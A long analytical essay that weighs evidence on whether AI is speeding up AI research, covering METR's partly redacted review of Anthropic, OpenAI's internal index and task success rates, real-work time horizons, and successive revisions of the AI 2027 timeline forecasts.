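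The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. They leave open how much of the gain came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's view that training compute wasn't responsible, since an AI company can also spend more on staff, experiments and data.

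It may even be compatible with METR's 80%, because money spent on running AI agents is both an input and a use of AI. An OpenAI chart, as dprkay reads it, shows that daily spending on AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in five weeks to $7,500 in mid-August, or almost $1.9 million over a working year. The real cost to OpenAI is probably much lower, but even at a tenth of that price, dprkay thinks spending can double only a few more times. A speed-up that depends on researchers using ever more AI would therefore fade sooner than one that comes from the AI getting better.

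METR saw no evidence that shortages of new algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. If that is right, the research-feedback loop could continue for at least another year. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, it isn't confident in its current view, and Anthropic redacted the details.

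### What Anthropic withheld

Because of the redactions, the public can see METR's conclusions but only part of the case for them. METR says the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. The material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would show whether anything like a 38-fold gain had taken place.

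Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

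His argument for secrecy is reasonable for details of training methods but weaker for summary figures, since OpenAI publishes success rates for its own research tasks.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts of the same facts. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

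METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so it is almost no evidence about the pace. But a reader's impression can depend heavily on which side of a round number a company reports.

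Anthropic also treats a doubling of its pace as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, thought the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

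METR had already found problems with Anthropic's evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to be of much use in assessing risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. In the autumn, METR reported finding that kind of speedup.

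METR's independence also has limits. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. Neither seems likely to have produced the result, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis to check.

### Why OpenAI's index rises more slowly

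OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 shows much slower progress. The company's internal capability index rises 16.4 points a year, compared with 14 for Epoch AI's public index and about 29 for AECI on METR's fitted trend. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If all these indices use the same scale and the rule holds, the doubling times are as follows.

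| Index | Points a year | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's public index | 14 | 4.3 |
| OpenAI's internal index | 16.4 | 3.7 |
| AECI before October 2025 | about 15 | 4.0 |
| AECI since October 2025 | about 29 | 2.1 |

OpenAI is therefore moving at about the speed Anthropic did before Anthropic sped up. That is hard to explain if coding agents doubled Anthropic's pace, because OpenAI's researchers also use them heavily.

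In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI saw a year earlier. Nostalgebraist points out that each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, but at different times. OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025.

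On this account, the two companies differ because OpenAI's baseline already includes its speed-up. There is then no need to explain why AI assistance would double the pace at one company and hardly affect it at the other. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so at least one company has doubled its pace without them.

METR excludes training compute, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, in which Anthropic just started spending more on reinforcement learning as part of a faster overall increase in compute. But a company can also learn to get more out of the same compute, and METR thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025, when Anthropic's trend changed.

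Once a company is in front, it should be harder for it to gain by catching up. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has now become the leader, as OpenAI did after 2024. If Anthropic keeps gaining 29 points a year and releases its models, Epoch AI's public index will have to rise much faster than 14 points a year. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its own index should rise more slowly instead. It's too early to tell which will happen, because Epoch AI's figure dates from September, before Anthropic had finished training its newest models.

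Extrapolating from smaller models is also risky. When dprkay left out Anthropic's large Mythos models, the remaining ones had gained almost 35 points a year, faster than the Mythos models. At those rates, the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models probably gained faster because Anthropic trains them partly on the larger models' output, which speeds up their progress only until they catch up.

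The benchmarks may differ too. An index made mostly of tasks that software can check will rise quickly if a company gets better at training on those tasks. METR lists AECI's focus on such tasks as one reason the index might overestimate the acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes recent scores harder to interpret. OpenAI interrupted some of its training this year, but the pauses were probably too short to explain a gap this large.

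### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI also publishes how often its models succeed at tasks its researchers give them, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. These success rates offer a way to test the arguments about skills on real work. If long tasks need few new skills, models that improve at two-hour tasks should improve at least as much at four-hour ones. If long-task skills are harder to train, models should improve more slowly at the longer tasks.

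Percentages are awkward for this comparison, because going from 50% to 60% is easier than going from 89% to 99%. Log-odds avoid much of the problem. The log-odds of success are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% chance has log-odds of zero, and an 80% chance has log-odds of about 1.39.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain |
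|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Log-odds, 2-to-4-hour tasks | −1.21 | −0.16 | 1.05 |
| Log-odds, 4-to-8-hour tasks | −1.90 | −0.62 | 1.28 |
| Penalty for doubling the length | 0.69 | 0.46 | |

Models improved at both lengths, but more at the longer one. Doubling a task's length doubled the odds of failure in March, but multiplied them by only 1.6 by October. On METR's own tasks, the multiplier averages about 1.8.

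If the penalty is falling, doublings should get easier. A gain of 0.69 in log-odds was enough for one doubling in March and would be enough for one and a half in October. Kokotajlo and Lifland would expect something like this as models get better at planning and correcting their mistakes. Newman worries about how slowly models learn from long tasks, which would suggest the opposite.

The effect is quite small, though. If the penalty had stayed at 0.69, models that completed 46% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks in October would have completed 30% of the 4-to-8-hour ones. They completed 35%, so the evidence for easier doublings is a difference of five percentage points. OpenAI would need about 1,600 tasks in each group in each of the two months to distinguish a change of that size from chance with 95% confidence.

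Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could easily produce those five points. Suppose researchers would have delegated 100 long tasks in October, and the models would have completed 30. If the researchers had learned to keep back 14 tasks that were bound to fail, the models would have completed 30 of 86, or 35%. Researchers have more reason to be selective about long tasks, because a failed eight-hour task wastes more time and money than a failed two-hour one.

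Researchers may also have changed the tasks they give to agents. Someone who has watched an agent misunderstand a vague request will write a clearer one next time, and clear instructions probably help most on long tasks. Researchers might also start handing over long jobs that are mostly repetitive, such as running the same experiment with 20 different settings. That would take a person all day, but it requires little more planning than running the experiment once.

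Success rates on delegated tasks can also stay flat while models get much better, because researchers give better models harder problems. This may partly explain why OpenAI's September report showed no clear trend from January to July, while its November report showed a large rise from March to October. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports.

Giving old and new models the same sample of past research tasks would remove most of these problems. OpenAI could run its March and October models on 500 tasks from March, with the original instructions, and see whether the penalty still falls. Even that test would only cover tasks of two to eight hours, far shorter than those for which Lifland expects the effect to matter.

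### How far real work lags behind the benchmarks

Ramez Naam thinks the main lesson of the companies' records is how short the tasks are. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google published its data with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. The data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend.

Naam compares these figures with the horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The predictions are roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times too long, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long. He finds that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long for real work.

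The 16 minutes for OpenAI already includes an adjustment in the models' favour. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure because researchers sometimes give an AI an ambiguous or impossible task, and sometimes the tools it relies on fail. These problems matter a lot at high success rates. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. At October's penalty for length, this would shrink the measured 80% horizon to about a third of its true value, but leave the 50% horizon at more than two-thirds.

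A large part of the remaining gap comes from whose work is timed. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. OpenAI's researchers are more like the maintainers. Dividing Naam's 33-fold gap by those factors leaves a roughly two- to sevenfold gap, or one to three doublings. Naam also notes this difference and puts it at up to tenfold. A tenfold difference would leave about a threefold gap.

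The nine-hour figure is a prediction. On Naam's own chart, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times the OpenAI figure, and the difference between newcomers and experts could explain that entire gap.

A constant gap wouldn't affect doubling times, so Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more here. In September he estimated OpenAI's real-work horizon at about 15 minutes, and the benchmark prediction was 16 times as long. In November his figures were 16 minutes and 33 times. The benchmark prediction had roughly doubled while the real horizon barely moved, though the comparison is rough because of OpenAI's new method and Naam's adjustment.

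OpenAI's success rates suggest that this result depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Assume that each group of tasks sits at the middle of its range on a doubling scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that the penalty for length is the same for shorter tasks. The success rates then imply these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 |
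| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |

Over the same seven months, progress looks fairly rapid at the 50% horizon and nearly stagnant at the 80% horizon. This is because a smaller penalty for length flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon much faster than the 80% horizon. The 80% row is extrapolated a long way, from tasks of several hours to tasks of a quarter of an hour, but it ends up close to Naam's estimate.

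Naam therefore has a good case that models are becoming reliable at real research work much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest, but a weaker case that they are making little progress on longer tasks. Whether reliability or progress on longer tasks matters more for the pace of AI research depends on how easily people can spot failures. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks saves a lot of time if a researcher can check its work in ten minutes, but saves no time overall if checking takes an hour.

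Anthropic has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether the company whose index is rising fastest is also improving fastest at real research.

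## How much the disagreement moves forecasts

To predict when AI will be able to take over AI research, forecasters have to pick a growth curve and extend it. The AI Futures Project has published several of these forecasts since April 2025 and stated most of its inputs, so readers can work out how much of each date comes from measurements and how much from the assumed shape of growth.

### The AI 2027 model

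In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario drew on a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding its best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months in the central case. The forecasters each put 40 to 45% weight on exponential growth, another 40 to 45% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and most of the rest on subexponential growth. Each forecaster also chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, to allow for the ways METR's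 tasks differ from real work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The model then adds a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortens the whole timeline to reflect AI's growing help with research.

The table leaves out those last two steps and uses the central values, with 2,000 working hours to a year.

| | Time to a 1.5-month horizon | Time to a 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
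| Equal doublings | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

With Lifland's requirement, the choice between constant and shrinking doubling times moves the forecast date by three years. Lifland's required horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years if doubling times stay constant but only eight months if they keep shrinking.

### titotal's critique

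titotal first objected to where the superexponential curve ends up. With these inputs, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, around the end of 2028. Asked for the horizon in 2030, the formula returns a complex number. A formula can still be a decent approximation before it breaks down, as titotal accepted, but the forecasters had offered little reason to trust this one.

That calculation doesn't use the starting horizon, so the curve would reach infinity on the same date even if AI systems could currently manage only a nanosecond of work. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This added 36 doublings, but the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The original code used exactly 15 minutes and exactly 10% in every run, so the published range of dates didn't include uncertainty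 about either value.

titotal ran the equations backwards to see whether they matched the past. They implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI's help with research. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30%. With the speedup from the equations included, the central superexponential curve clearly missed METR's earlier measurements. The exponential curve came closer, but the speedup shortened its doubling times too, so it was no longer exponential in calendar time.

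Even a close fit to METR's data leaves the forecast uncertain. titotal fitted the same kind of superexponential curve to the data and found a close match when each doubling was 8.4% shorter than the last. A different accelerating curve, also with three adjustable numbers, matched the data about as well. The first curve gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the second gives one of a few months.

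The code also differed from the write-up. The forecasters' preferred method began with the date when AI would match the best human score on METR's RE-Bench tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, with an 80% interval for that date from early 2026 to early 2027. The code instead used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand, and Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the hand-entered dates in one of the write-up's tables, but still thought readers would get the wrong idea.

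The forecast's best-known chart did not come from its model. The chart's caption gave a 15% reduction in time per doubling, while the model used 10%. Two of the forecast's authors had shared versions of the chart as evidence that new AI models were following the forecast.

### What the authors corrected

The forecasters rejected most of the critique but paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. The most important one titotal found was in the research boost. In the central case, AI multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives

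1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The mistake made research speed up far too early. Fixing that mistake alone delayed the median by nine months. All the corrections from the two critiques, plus a few small ones from the group itself, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Mistakes and omissions therefore accounted for 27 months, not far short of the three-year difference that the choice of curve makes in the table above.

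The corrected superexponential curve fits the past much better, and the exponential one fits worse. The forecasters admitted this was partly luck, because they hadn't checked either curve against the past before publishing.

The group answered the nanosecond objection by arguing that doubling times should depend on the horizon AI has reached, not on the date. If AI were at 7.5 minutes instead of 15, it would first need a doubling that took 4.5/0.9 = 5 months, and everything after that would happen five months later. By the same rule, starting from 15 nanoseconds would delay the curve by about 160 years. This is a good answer, but it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 5% or zero. For that, the group relied on the argument that long tasks need few new skills.

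The forecasters didn't fully trust their own model's dates either. Before the corrections, the two methods gave Lifland medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his overall median was 2030, mostly because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays. He was right to make that adjustment, though he had to judge its size without a calculation.

### One parameter

In December 2025, the group replaced this with the AI Futures Model, which ties horizons to effective compute instead of calendar time. A forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder needs. The model calculates how much effective compute reaching that horizon would take, then projects when a company will have that much, based on its chips, staff and help from AI.

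The model's doubling difficulty growth factor is how much effective compute each doubling takes, in factors of ten, relative to the previous one. The group's median was 0.92. With the factor set to 1, the trend can speed up only if effective compute starts growing faster.

A simplified version shows how much depends on this. It uses Kokotajlo's estimates from that winter of 5.5 months for the first doubling and three years for the required 80% horizon. It also assumes that AI starts from a horizon of 30 minutes in December 2025 and that effective compute grows at a steady rate.

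| Doubling difficulty growth factor | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | early 2028 |
| 0.9 | mid-2029 |
| 0.92 | late 2029 |
| 1 | early 2032 |
| 1.1 | early 2038 |
| 1.2 | late 2050 |

The row for 0.92 agrees with the median Kokotajlo published at the time, and setting the factor to 1 adds more than two years. METR says this parameter can put the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. It doesn't give the values it used, but 0.8 and 1.2 produce the same range here. In the full model, slower growth in compute would make the late dates even later, and research feedback would make dates earlier.

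Lowering the factor from 1 to 0.8 moves the forecast date four years earlier, but raising it to 1.2 moves it more than eighteen years later. A forecaster who thinks the factor is equally likely to be a little above or a little below 1 should therefore give substantial probability to late dates, even if their median date is quite early.

### Data and judgement in the 2026 updates

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes these changes partly to data. The group had switched to METR's larger task suite and added newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Partly as a result, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also made a judgement based on how much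 Opus 4.6 had impressed him, lowering the horizon he thought an automated coder needed from three years to one.

The simplified calculation starts from Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February 2026. With Kokotajlo's old estimates, the automated coder arrives in October 2029. The shorter doubling time alone brings that forward by a year, to October 2028, and adding the lower requirement brings it forward by another three months, to July 2028. If all doublings were equally hard, the lower requirement would have brought it forward by six months.

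The first change also rests partly on judgement, though. METR's doubling times were about three months since 2024 and more than six months since 2019. Four months is one person's compromise between them, and Lifland chose a slightly different number from the same measurements.

In August, the group made time horizons less important to the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that disagreement over superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the part above 1.

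Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift from an automated coder at 20, and assumed that the excess (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

With so few doublings left under the new measure, the shape of the curve matters much less. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the automated coder would arrive only three months earlier. But the date depends heavily on how much AI helps today, which is hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff put it at 4. With an uplift of 1.1 and Kokotajlo's other inputs, the automated coder arrives in October 2029. With the staff's figure of 4 and the 3.5-month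 doubling time that the group derived from the surveys, it arrives around the end of May 2027, more than two years earlier.

The group's third measure was revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters again had to guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow and assumed a five- to sevenfold increase.

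Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he supplied the key guesses for all three, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although the forecasters mostly avoided looking at results while choosing their numbers. Brendan Halstead trusted the output less and, to allow for unknowns, lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

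### After METR's November assessment

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. They now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The term means an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

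They start from an estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This follows from METR's estimates that Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace with AI's help and would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without it. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

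Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods, all of which pointed to 2027 or 2028.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | late 2027 |
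| Trend in staff's reported productivity | mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. The model behind it gave what happened less than a 4% chance, so either something unlikely happened or the model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the few runs that matched METR's estimate aren't a good guide to what comes next. The group was still looking for what had gone wrong when it published. The date also moved later when the group kept only runs in which AI's contribution in May was lower, at 1.2-fold.

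The research-taste trend is more informative because it assumes no further acceleration from automation, yet it still gives 2027. If the recent pace continues, AI will reach the milestone within about a year, whether or not later doublings are easier. This forecast does depend on METR's estimate of the recent pace. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 or 3, which METR considered possible, and AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2-fold or 2.1-fold. At the low end, Anthropic would only just have reached the speed-up that the group considers possible for May.

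So the November change rests on new data, but the data include a guess about causes, and the methods extrapolate a date from a short trend. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks shorter timelines are right but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks they should have updated months earlier on what the companies were saying instead of waiting for METR to confirm it.

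Here is how the two main forecasters' medians have moved.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In November, Lifland expected the last milestone about three years earlier than he had expected an automated coder in April, even though the last milestone is harder.

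### The score so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened by February 2026. Progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that average a worse guide. By July, their estimate had risen to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on what they counted.

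Part of that rise may come from a change in what they graded. In August they dropped predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. They also recorded clear misses. China had not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey showed no increase in how much the public cared about AI.

Outside reviewers have reached different conclusions, partly because they looked at different predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that nearly everything forecast for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and estimated that reality was about one month behind the scenario. Because the scenario was only a few months old, that delay implies roughly 80% of the predicted pace. The review also notes that these were the easiest predictions to check.

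Second Thoughts gave a less favourable assessment. The 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the authors estimated that AI's boost to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction, though one author replied that revenue had since overtaken it. The 17% figure was low partly because the authors had corrected their baseline, having come to believe that AI was helping research less in early 2025 than they originally thought.

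By November, the evidence on uplift had reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the AI-driven acceleration METR found is five months ahead of the scenario. Naam instead notes that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted. Both can be right if AI helps researchers a lot but isn't reliable enough to work alone, which is roughly how METR described the situation at Anthropic.

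Progress accelerates in the AI 2027 scenario, so these scores could eventually test whether real doublings are speeding up. If real doublings all took the same time, progress should fall further behind the scenario each quarter. Instead, it has caught up somewhat on the authors' measures. This is only mild evidence of acceleration, because the list of graded predictions changes between rounds.

### What steady doublings predict

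If METR's long-run trend continued without acceleration, titotal calculated, the 80% horizon would reach Jurkovic's month and a half in 2031 and Lifland's ten years in 2035. METR's own extension of the trend gave a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2030. Whitfill and colleagues, who expected compute growth to slow, put that milestone in 2033.

Those dates are all based on the older pace of about one doubling every seven months. The next table instead starts from Claude Mythos Preview's four-hour 80% horizon in April 2026 and uses the UK AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.2 months.

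| Required 80% horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | late 2027 | May 2028 | late 2028 |
| 10 years | late 2028 | mid-2030 | early 2034 |

The steady forecast, which doesn't assume that doublings will keep getting shorter, is now three to five years earlier than when titotal made it. Whether doublings keep getting shorter now changes the forecast by about a year under Jurkovic's view of what a superhuman coder needs, and by more than five years under Lifland's original requirement.
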